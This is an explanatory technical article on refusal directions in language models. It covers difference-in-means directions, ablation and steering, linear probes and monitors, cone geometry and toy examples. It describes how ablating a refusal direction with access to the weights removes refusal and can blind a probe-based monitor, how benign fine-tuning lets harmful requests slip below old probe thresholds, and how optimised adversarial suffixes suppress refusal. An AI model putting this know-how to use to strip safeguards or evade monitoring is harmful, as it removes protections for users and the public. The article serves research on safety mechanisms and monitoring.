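# Why Removing or Monitoring a Single Safety Direction Can Fail

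## Directions, ablation and probes in a language model

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Refusal depends on long lists of numbers that the model computes while it processes text. In 2024, a group of researchers showed that they could switch off refusal in many chat models by deleting one component of those numbers, and could make the same models refuse harmless requests by adding it. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can use this finding to remove refusal. Developers would like to know whether measuring such a component could reveal harmful use. Both ideas rely on a few linear algebra operations, and people often claim more about them than those operations justify.

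### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the activation at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

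Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer deletes it. According to Elhage and colleagues, the vector contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It contains 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, one of the models that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. This leaves room for different layers to store different information in different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some directions, and its dimension is the smallest number of directions needed to generate it.

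The individual coordinates of an activation have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve many coordinates. A direction r is a vector of length one. The component of an activation h along r is the dot product r·h, which is found by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing the results.

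### The basic operations

Researchers usually find a direction by comparing a model's activations on two classes of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They average the activations for each class, subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean, and scale the result to length one to get the difference-in-means direction. For example, suppose activations had only three coordinates, with a harmful mean of (3, 4, 1) and a harmless mean of (0, 0, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0) and its length is 5, so the direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

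Now take a new activation, h = (2, 1, 5). Its component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

With α = 3 the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4, 5), and its component along r rises from 2 to 5. A negative α lowers the component. Steering moves every activation by the same amount.

Ablation subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

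h′ = h − (r·h)r

Here that means subtracting 2r, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5). The component along r is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and it would be zero for any starting activation. The part of the activation perpendicular to r does not change.

The same idea extends to several directions at once. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, write it as

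h′ = h − Ph

where P is the matrix that projects an activation onto the subspace. If the directions are at right angles to one another, Ph is simply the sum of the separate components. If they overlap, subtracting the components one by one goes wrong. Add a second direction q = (1, 0, 0) to the example. Together r and q generate the whole plane of the first two coordinates, so Ph = (2, 1, 0) and the correct result is (0, 0, 5). Ablating r and afterwards q gives (0, −0.6, 5), which has a component of −0.48 along r. The second subtraction has put back some of what the first took out.

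A linear probe changes nothing in the model. It is a small classifier that computes a score from an activation and compares the score with a threshold:

s = w·h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses such a probe to detect statements that a source text does not support, typically with a threshold of zero. With w = r and b = −1, the activation (2, 1, 5) scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is above zero, so the probe flags it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. A common version averages the weighted sums over all the tokens of a text, so three tokens with sums of 4, 1 and 1 give an average of 2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses this version as a baseline.

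A monitor is one or more probes with a threshold, running alongside the model. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live models and identifies the residual stream as the standard place to attach probes. It treats reading activations and editing them as separate lines of work.

### The single-direction account of refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied these operations to 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions from harmful and harmless instructions and selected one that controlled refusal well. They first announced the result in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, on 27 April 2024, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year.

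They then ablated the direction throughout each model's computation, so that no later layer could write it back in, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction on harmless requests, the models began to refuse. Wang and colleagues explain that both tests are needed because adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while ablating it gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. Their own experiments reproduced both effects for safety refusals in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

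In Llama-3 8B, ablation cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 0.95 to 0.01. That rate is measured by matching stock refusal phrases, and a model can avoid those phrases and still give a useless answer. So Arditi and colleagues also measured a safety score, the share of answers that a separate classifier judged safe. It fell from 0.97 to 0.15, so most answers after ablation were harmful, though not as many as the refusal rate alone would suggest.

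The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 80% of test requests without its default system prompt, but only about 23% with it. That prompt asks for safe answers, so the edited model had probably lost its trained tendency to refuse but could still decline when told to.

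Side effects were small on most tests of general ability, but Arditi and colleagues saw scores drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger and colleagues later ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models and measured losses of 3.0 to 8.3 points on the same test, so the direction evidently encodes something besides refusal.

Arditi and colleagues used heuristics to choose their direction, and they present the result as proof that such a direction exists, without claiming to have found the best one. They tested only open models, so larger or proprietary ones might differ. They also leave open what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when someone adds or removes it, but the vector itself might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole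 sets of refusal directions, which they call concept cones, so the "single" direction in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper is not the only one.

### Three separate claims

Three conclusions that people might draw from a demonstration of this kind need separate tests: that the behaviour has stopped, that the information behind it is gone, and that a monitor on the same direction would catch the behaviour.

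Running the model and checking its answers shows whether a behaviour has stopped. The effect of ablating a direction can vary a good deal between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated one direction and measured refusal on held-out requests. The refusal rate fell from 1.000 to 0.000 in a Qwen model, but only from 0.900 to 0.475 in a Llama model, where about half of the refusals remained.

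A change in a model's answers does not show that the underlying information is gone from its activations. Ablation guarantees only that the activation vector has no component along the chosen direction, so related information may remain in the rest of the vector. Arditi and colleagues noticed that an edited model could still identify which requests to refuse, even though it no longer refused them. Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ablation reduced its refusal rate from 0.25 to 0.00, but a probe for moral content kept an accuracy of 100%, and the model's performance on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. This evidence is limited because the model refused only a quarter of the requests before ablation, and recognising moral content is not quite the same as recognising a harmful request. It still shows that a model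 can lose a behaviour while keeping closely related knowledge.

Ablating the refusal direction can disable a monitor that relies on it. Suppose a probe uses the refusal direction r as its weights, as in the example above, and someone ablates r before the probe reads the activations. Every activation then has a component of zero along r, so every request gets the same score, b. In the example, b is −1, so the probe flags no requests, including harmful ones.

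Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, describe a less obvious case, one without ablation. They fine-tuned (further trained) eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions, maths problems and medical questions. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 answered harmful requests more often than before, by at least ten percentage points. The researchers fitted probes for harmfulness on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones.

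The old probes' performance depended on the token at which they were applied. At the last token of the request, they separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. The AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, was never below 0.9987, even for a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A chat model's input continues for a few tokens after the request with fixed text from the chat template, which marks the start of the assistant's turn. At the last token of that text, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

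Refusal had weakened, but the information was still there, and whether a monitor worked depended on which token it measured. In most of these models, the token where monitoring worked badly is also the one at which Arditi and colleagues' method defines the refusal direction. Monitoring failed there mainly because of the threshold. Harmful requests still scored above harmless ones (AUROC at least 0.981), but many had drifted below the old threshold, and a new one would have separated the two groups. A developer who had fine-tuned the model without rechecking the monitor would not have known that it was missing these requests. The near-perfect scores also call for some caution, because the probes were weaker on requests from sources outside their training data and nobody in the study was trying to evade them.

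### Who can change activations

Steering and ablation require access to the model's internals. Someone who has downloaded the weights has what researchers call white-box access. They can edit activations, or build the ablation into the weights permanently and pass the altered model on. An ordinary user of a hosted model has black-box access and controls only the input text. Customers of a fine-tuning service fall in between because they supply training data. Cao and colleagues showed that even harmless data can weaken refusal.

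Success with the first kind of access does not establish success with the second. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces. The possible prompts form a countable set, so the activations they lead to are isolated points in a continuous space. For any two prompts, the proof considers the distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other, as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing parameters for which the distance is not zero. The argument covers difference-in-means directions as well as random ones. Even if a steering vector is chosen to force a match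 at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The theorem concerns exact matches, however, and would also apply to a nudge too small to change the model's answers. For safety, it matters more whether some prompt can bring the activations close enough to the steered ones to have the same effect, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. A user also doesn't need to reproduce the same internal state to get the same answer. In one of their experiments, a long series of examples in the prompt overcame refusal while the activations moved further from the steered ones.

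In their comparison of attacks, a simple text attack on the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 92.8% of harmful requests, and steering succeeded on 99.0%. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training to make it more robust. Against a version trained this way, the text attack succeeded on 0.0% of requests, but steering still succeeded on 91.0%. A single figure for robustness would hide this difference. These rates come from checking answers for refusal phrases, so they may overstate how many answers were actually harmful.

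Text in a prompt can weaken a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one model and one adversarial suffix, a string of characters added to the end of a request, and found that the suffix suppressed the refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to weaken a different refusal direction. These suffixes weakened it and overcame refusal 36% of the time. Searching for a suffix this way requires access to the model's weights, but using one does not.

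Whether a monitor is useful also depends on the kind of access people have to the model. People who run a model on their own machines can leave the monitor out. The operator of a hosted model controls both the model and the monitor, so an outsider can try to evade detection only through the text they send.

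## How one score can respond to many directions

A model with several refusal directions may have only one refusal mechanism. It could compute a single number, refuse whenever that number is high, and still respond to dozens of directions at right angles to one another, because moving along any of them changes the number a little. A model with several separate mechanisms could respond to the same directions, so finding them doesn't establish how many mechanisms a model has. The difference determines how many directions a developer has to ablate or monitor. Small examples with known answers show which experiments can distinguish the two cases.

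### A limit on the number of directions

Suppose refusal depends on a score that the model computes from an activation. The gradient g of the score is the vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length ‖g‖ is the rate of that rise. For a linear score w·h, the gradient is w at every activation. A short step of length s along a unit direction r changes the score by about s‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between r and g. The cosine is 1 if the two are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. If the score has to change by γ to cross the refusal threshold, steering along r works only if the cosine is at least

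α = γ / (s‖g‖)

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many orthogonal directions can meet such a condition. They were studying adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Their gradient was that of the model's error, but the geometry is the same. Take k orthogonal unit vectors r₁, …, rₖ, each with a cosine of at least α with g. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of g along these vectors cannot add up to more than the squared length of g:

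kα²‖g‖² ≤ (r₁·g)² + … + (rₖ·g)² ≤ ‖g‖²

Dividing by α²‖g‖² gives k ≤ 1/α². A cosine of 0.5 therefore allows at most 4 directions, 0.2 allows 25 and 0.1 allows 100, provided the space has that many dimensions. A gradient g with equal components along 25 orthogonal axes and none elsewhere reaches this limit, because its cosine with each axis is 1/√25 = 0.2.

The count depends on how far the experimenter is willing to push. Doubling the step length s halves α, which quadruples the number of directions that can work. It also depends on how strictly one insists on right angles. Suppose the directions may have cosines of up to δ with one another. Their sum then has a component of at least kα along g and a squared length of at most k + k(k − 1)δ, so k²α² cannot exceed k + k(k − 1)δ. Rearranged, this is

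k ≤ (1 − δ) / (α² − δ)

as long as δ is smaller than α². With α = 0.2, allowing overlaps of just 0.02 raises the limit from 25 to 49.

Most directions still have very little effect on the score. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the size of the larger Qwen model mentioned earlier, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√5120, or 0.014, with any given gradient. A cosine of 0.2 is about 14 times larger.

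### Counts from image models

Tramèr and colleagues also used the result to search for directions. For each image, they constructed a set of orthogonal directions, all partly aligned with the gradient, and checked which ones changed the model's answer. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found an average of 44.28 such directions per image in a small fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 also fooled a second network not used in the search. In a pair of convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the first network and 2.24 also fooled the second.

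In a set of 44 such directions, each has a cosine of only about 0.15 with the gradient. This does not mean that the network had 44 separate mechanisms for recognising digits. The counts also depend on the search method. Another method, based on convex optimisation, found an average of only 2.58 directions for the fully connected network.

Later that year, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) repeated the search in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* on Inception v3, a much larger image classifier. They found more than 50 orthogonal directions for 30% of the images. They also suggested calling these directions a "cone" instead of a "subspace", the earlier term, because a subspace contains the zero vector, and adding zero to an image cannot fool the classifier.

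Their results show that a search can find few directions even when a model is still vulnerable. In a version of Inception v3 trained to resist adversarial examples, the search found no directions for about 80% of images when it allowed larger changes. Yet attacks computed on other models raised this version's error rate from 22.0% to as much as 40.8%. Training had made the gradient a poor guide to how the model behaves slightly further from the original image, so a search that followed the gradient often found nothing.

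In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) confined attacks to random subspaces. When attacks were limited by Euclidean length, success depended on the length of the change multiplied by the square root of the share of dimensions available. An attacker confined to a hundredth of the dimensions would need a change ten times as long to do as well as one who could use them all. A linear score would behave the same way, because a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions contains, on average, a hundredth of the gradient's squared length. This suggests that linear geometry explains much of these results, at least for image classifiers.

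### Example A: one score

A toy model has an activation vector h with four coordinates. It computes the score w·h, where w = (½, ½, ½, ½) has length one, and refuses if the score exceeds 3.5. A harmful request produces h = (2, 2, 2, 2), which scores 4, so the model refuses.

Ablating the first axis turns the activation into (0, 2, 2, 2), which lowers the score to 3 and ends refusal. Ablating any other single axis has the same effect. A harmless request at (1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6) scores 3.2, and raising any one coordinate by 1 brings the score to 3.7, so the model refuses. The four axes are perpendicular and each passes both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, yet refusal depends on a single score. Each axis has a cosine of 0.5 with w, and the bound allows at most four perpendicular directions this well aligned.

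Ablating w itself leaves (0, 0, 0, 0), with a score of 0, whereas ablating an axis removes only that coordinate's contribution. For a unit direction r, the score after ablation is

w·h′ = w·h − (r·h)(r·w)

The drop in score from ablating r depends both on how well r lines up with w and on how much of r the activation contains, so the limit differs slightly from the one for steering. If w has length one, at most ‖h‖/m orthogonal directions can each lower the score by m or more when ablated, because the drops can't add up to more than ‖h‖ (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Here h has length 4 and the score has to fall by 0.5, so the limit would be eight in a larger space, but this space has only four dimensions and can hold at most four orthogonal directions.

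If the model refused above 2.5, with the same weights and activation, ablating any one axis would still leave a score of 3, so the model would still refuse. An experimenter who tested the axes one at a time would find no refusal direction. The number of directions whose ablation stops refusal therefore depends on how close the test requests are to the threshold, as well as on the model.

Ablating a mixture of the axes lowers the score further. For example, ablating the direction halfway between the first two axes gives (0, 0, 2, 2), with a score of 2. Every non-negative combination of the four axes has a cosine of at least 0.5 with w, and ablating any such combination ends refusal for this request. The four axes therefore generate a four-dimensional concept cone, although there is only one score. Wollschläger and colleagues found a cone of several dimensions for refusal, but finding such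 a cone doesn't establish how many scores produce it.

Experiments on language models have found dissimilar vectors with similar effects. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) derived refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B using the difference in means and two methods that involved training. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. They then traced each vector's circuit, the subset of the model's internal connections that carries its effect, and found that the circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10%.

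Low cosines like these are compatible with a single score. If two vectors each have cosine c with w and their remaining components are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is c². Pairwise cosines from 0.10 to 0.42 would therefore arise from vectors whose cosines with w were between about 0.32 and 0.65. The shared circuits make a common mechanism more plausible but do not prove that it computes a single score, since the same connections could carry several numbers.

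Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make the general argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, a steering vector's effect on the output is approximately linear, and some directions have almost no effect. Adding any of these directions to a steering vector gives a different vector with nearly the same effect. In example A, adding (2, 0, 0, 0) raises the score by exactly as much as adding w, so an experimenter who saw only the score could not tell which of the two the model used.

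The experiments covered five traits, including formality and politeness, in one Llama and one Qwen model. Adding random orthogonal vectors to a steering vector made little difference to the traits that classifiers detected in the output. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors pointed about 123 degrees apart. Their effects may have been similar only because neither vector changed sentiment much, so this case is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument.

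### Example B: two detectors

The second toy model has two coordinates and refuses if either exceeds 0.5. The coordinates might respond to different kinds of harm, for instance. One harmful request is at (2, 0) and another is at (0, 2).

Any direction in this plane has the form (cos θ, sin θ). Ablating it moves the two requests to

(2 sin²θ, −2 sin θ cos θ) and (−2 sin θ cos θ, 2 cos²θ)

To end refusal for both requests, 2 sin²θ and 2 cos²θ would each have to be at most 0.5, so their sum could be at most 1. But their sum is always 2, because sin²θ + cos²θ = 1, so ablating a single direction cannot disable both detectors. Ablating the first axis disables the first detector but leaves the second request at (0, 2), where the model still refuses. Ablating both axes sends both requests to (0, 0) and ends refusal.

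Removing the direction halfway between the axes works worst. It leaves the requests at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the model refuses both. Blending two working directions gave a better one in example A, but here it gives one that disables neither detector, so blending is a useful test for telling the structures apart.

Difference-in-means, the standard way of finding a direction, has this problem. If harmless requests sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones are split evenly between (2, 0) and (0, 2), the direction it finds is halfway between the two axes. Adding enough of that direction causes refusal, but ablating it prevents no refusals. If instead 90% of the harmful requests sit at (2, 0), the direction is close to the first axis, and ablating it cuts the refusal rate from 100% to 10%. An experimenter could easily mistake this for near-complete success with one direction, because few requests in the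 test set activate the second detector, which is still intact.

Steering can also hide the existence of the second detector. Subtracting 1.5 from both coordinates moves the requests to (0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0.5). Neither has a coordinate above 0.5, so one steering vector has switched off both detectors, which no single ablation could do. Unlike ablation, steering moves an activation along a direction even when the activation has no component along it. Success with one steering vector is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour depends on one dimension.

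A monitor on the first axis scores the second request at 0 and misses it. The halfway direction does better because it gives both requests a score of 1.41 and harmless requests at the origin a score of 0, but it can rank requests wrongly near the threshold. It scores (0.4, 0.4), which the model answers, at 0.57 and (0.6, 0), which the model refuses, at 0.42, so no threshold on this direction can reproduce the model's rule. Two probes, one on each axis, would reproduce it exactly if an alarm were raised whenever either score exceeded 0.5.

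*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports a loose parallel in one reasoning model. Both the model's activations and its written reasoning supported refusal, so steering the activations while keeping the original reasoning fixed reversed fewer than half of the refusals.

### A concept laid out on a circle

In example B, each request used one coordinate and left the other at zero, so it makes sense to describe the plane as two separate features. Some concepts can't be divided this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. Example B is reducible because its two parts are never active together. Points spread around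 a circle are irreducible because the two coordinates of each point depend on each other no matter how the axes are rotated.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of learned directions. They grouped similar directions and looked at the shape of the activations within each group. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in calendar order around circles.

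They then asked models to do calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right. To test whether the circle affected the answers, they moved an activation to a different day's position on the circle and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also had the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this task.

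The seven days can be placed evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Ablating the first axis leaves only the second coordinate, which takes seven different values (0, ±0.43, ±0.78 and ±0.97), so every day is still recognisable. Ablating the second axis does more damage, because it merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday, leaving only Monday distinct. Ablating any single direction in this plane removes exactly half of the variation, so removing all of it requires ablating both dimensions.

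Steering also has trouble with circles. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday pushes the activation outwards and slightly back towards Wednesday, rather than producing Friday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, which adding the same vector to each day cannot provide. *Manifold Steering* describes the general task as one of ["finding the right geometry"].

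*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a curve through the seven days of the week instead of along a straight line.

Later work suggests that the circle may not represent time continuously between days. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the space between days represented time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two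 hours.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle of weekdays at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Someone who tested only weak steering on such a feature might wrongly conclude that it had no effect. The researchers caution that weekdays are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

The model may not compute with the circle, either. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but answers questions about them with ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The plane of the circle also may not contain everything about the concept. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows an example in which the months also rise and fall along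 a third dimension. If a language model represents months this way, ablating the plane would leave some information about them intact.

### What each structure predicts

The three structures give different results in the same experiments:

| Experiment | One score | Two detectors | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with one vector | Any vector with a component along w changes the score, but poorly aligned ones must be longer | One vector can switch off both detectors | A fixed vector moves different values in different ways |
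| Ablating one direction | Ablating w is enough; other directions work if the score is close to the threshold | Disables one detector at most | Leaves half of the variation |
| Ablating a blend of two working directions | Works better than either alone | Can fail completely | Leaves half of the variation, like any direction in the plane |
| Joint ablation | Adds nothing once w is included | Ablating both axes disables both detectors | Ablating the plane removes the circle, but not related information elsewhere |
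| Monitor on one direction | On w, matches the model's rule; on another direction, can miss refusals | On one axis, misses requests that only the other detector catches | Can pick out one value, but not every group of values |

Applying this table to refusal is an inference from the geometry. The counts of adversarial directions come from image classifiers, and the circles come from calendar words. Refusal may combine these structures or have none of them.

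With that caution, the table can help interpret the earlier results. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated refusal in some models by ablating one direction. A single score would explain this, but so would two detectors if almost all the test requests activated the same one. In the Llama model that Reblitz-Richardson tested, about half the refusals remained after ablation. These could come from a second detector, or from a single score that was poorly aligned with the ablated direction.

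The remaining refusals can help distinguish these explanations. If a better-aligned direction removes them along with the others, one score can explain the results. If they cluster in particular kinds of request, and every direction that removes them brings other refusals back, two detectors become more likely. Failing to find a single direction that removes all refusals is weaker evidence for two detectors, because the search may have missed one that exists.

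## How many directions control refusal of harmful requests

Researchers have reported different numbers of directions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found concept cones of up to five dimensions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found one dominant direction and several smaller ones. Wang and colleagues found that a single direction was enough. The three groups worked with different models and counted different things, so all three results could be true. None of them settles whether refusal depends on one score or on several separate detectors.

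### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They started with a random direction and adjusted it step by step towards three goals, instead of averaging activations. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests.

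Optimising a single direction made little difference to how well ablation worked. On a standard set of harmful requests, ablating the optimised direction succeeded 53.5% to 80.3% of the time, depending on the model, according to a classifier that scores how harmful an answer is. The difference-in-means direction was always within 2.3 percentage points of this. But ablating the optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by only 1.8 to 4.4 points, compared with up to 8.3 for the difference-in-means direction. Much of the damage from ablating the difference-in-means direction therefore comes from parts of it that aren't needed for ablation to work.

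The researchers then searched for sets of perpendicular directions whose non-negative combinations, which form a cone, also control refusal. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but the weakest sampled directions gradually became much less effective as the dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B this drop was sharp at five dimensions, and within the Qwen family the smaller models declined faster than the larger ones. Inducing refusal was easier than removing it, and most directions in the higher-dimensional Qwen cones could still induce it.

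A single score would produce the same decline. Suppose refusal depends on a score w·h, where w has length one and the activation h points along w. Ablating a direction with cosine c to w then removes a share c² of the score. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so in a cone built from k such directions, the weakest removes at most 1/k of the score, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. A direction in the middle of the cone can still line up with w and remove the whole score. Wollschläger and colleagues also report that the directions at the edges of a cone tend to fail first.

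They suggest that larger models support higher-dimensional cones because their activations have more coordinates. But even the smallest Qwen model has 1,536 coordinates, enough for far more than five perpendicular directions. Another possible reason is that ablating even a single direction worked less well in the smallest model, succeeding about 53% of the time compared with about 76% in the largest. Slightly worse directions would therefore have become useless sooner in the smallest model.

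Another experiment tested whether the directions in a cone complement one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from the four-dimensional cone, tried each one on every request and kept the best result. For comparison, they ablated a single direction and randomly sampled the same number of answers. Using several directions worked better with few attempts. With many attempts, random variation in the answers mattered more than the choice of direction.

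Wollschläger and colleagues think the directions probably influence complementary mechanisms. But the best direction to ablate can differ between requests even if the model uses only one refusal score. In example A, where a model refuses if half the sum of four coordinates exceeds 3.5, a request at (3.4, 3.4, 0.6, 0.6) and another at (0.6, 0.6, 3.4, 3.4) both score 4. Ablating the first axis lowers their scores to 2.3 and 3.7, so it ends refusal only for the first request. Ablating the third axis ends refusal only for the second. Choosing the better axis for each request therefore ends refusal for both.

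### Representational independence

Ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. At any one layer, ablating a direction r leaves the component along a perpendicular direction q unchanged, but later layers compute their outputs from the altered activation and may write less along q as a result. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

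They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. It requires that ablating one direction leave the other just as strongly represented at every layer considered. They measure this by the cosine between the activation and the direction:

cos(h, r) = cos(h₍q₎, r) and cos(h, q) = cos(h₍r₎, q)

Here h is the normal activation at a layer, and h₍q₎ is the activation there when q has been ablated up to that point. The condition covers both direct and indirect effects, because any change that an early ablation causes in a later layer shows up in that layer's cosine.

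To find such directions, the researchers added to their search a penalty for changes in these cosines. They looked for directions one at a time, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and all earlier ones. Each one removed refusal much more often than a random direction, but the later ones worked less well. This could mean that the model has only a few independent directions, or that the search became harder as the constraints accumulated.

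They then ablated several of the independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Success rose with each direction added. With four or more, it was higher than when ablating the difference-in-means direction, though further gains were smaller. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not improve success. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal and correspond to separate mechanisms.

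A single score could produce both of these results. If a request in example A is at (2, 2, 2, 2) and the next layer writes its decision to a fifth coordinate, ablating the first axis leaves the second, third and fourth coordinates at 2, before and after the decision. The activation's cosines with those three axes rise slightly because the activation gets shorter, but this would hardly matter in a real activation with thousands of other coordinates. The four axes are then representationally independent for practical purposes, even though they all feed the same score.

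Joint ablation of these axes also follows the pattern the researchers observed. Ablating one, two, three or four axes lowers the score from 4 to 3, 2, 1 or 0, respectively. Ablating a difference-in-means direction that is slightly off, with a cosine of 0.9 to w, lowers it to 4 − 4 × 0.9² = 0.76. Ablating up to three axes therefore lowers the score less than ablating this direction does, and ablating all four lowers it more.

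Wollschläger and colleagues compared joint ablation only with ablating the difference-in-means direction, which is not necessarily the best single direction. A comparison with the best one would be more informative, because joint ablation can't improve on it in example A, which has one score, but can in example B, which has two detectors.

They acknowledge that their method may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, because they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. They also can't rule out that their search missed other regions of activation space that control refusal.

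### One dominant direction and several smaller ones

To study what a model learns from additional safety training, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Training lowered the average harmfulness score of the model's answers to these prompts from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and split the change into perpendicular directions, ordered by size.

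The number of directions needed to describe the change depended on the layer and the training method. With supervised training on labelled prompts, one direction was enough in the early layers. The number then rose, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and returned to one at the last layer. With training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the number was still rising at the last layer.

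The largest direction, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted in later layers whether the model would refuse. Removing it eliminated the trained model's refusals. Removing one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks that rely on imagined scenarios, but it still refused the other types. Neither removal did much harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

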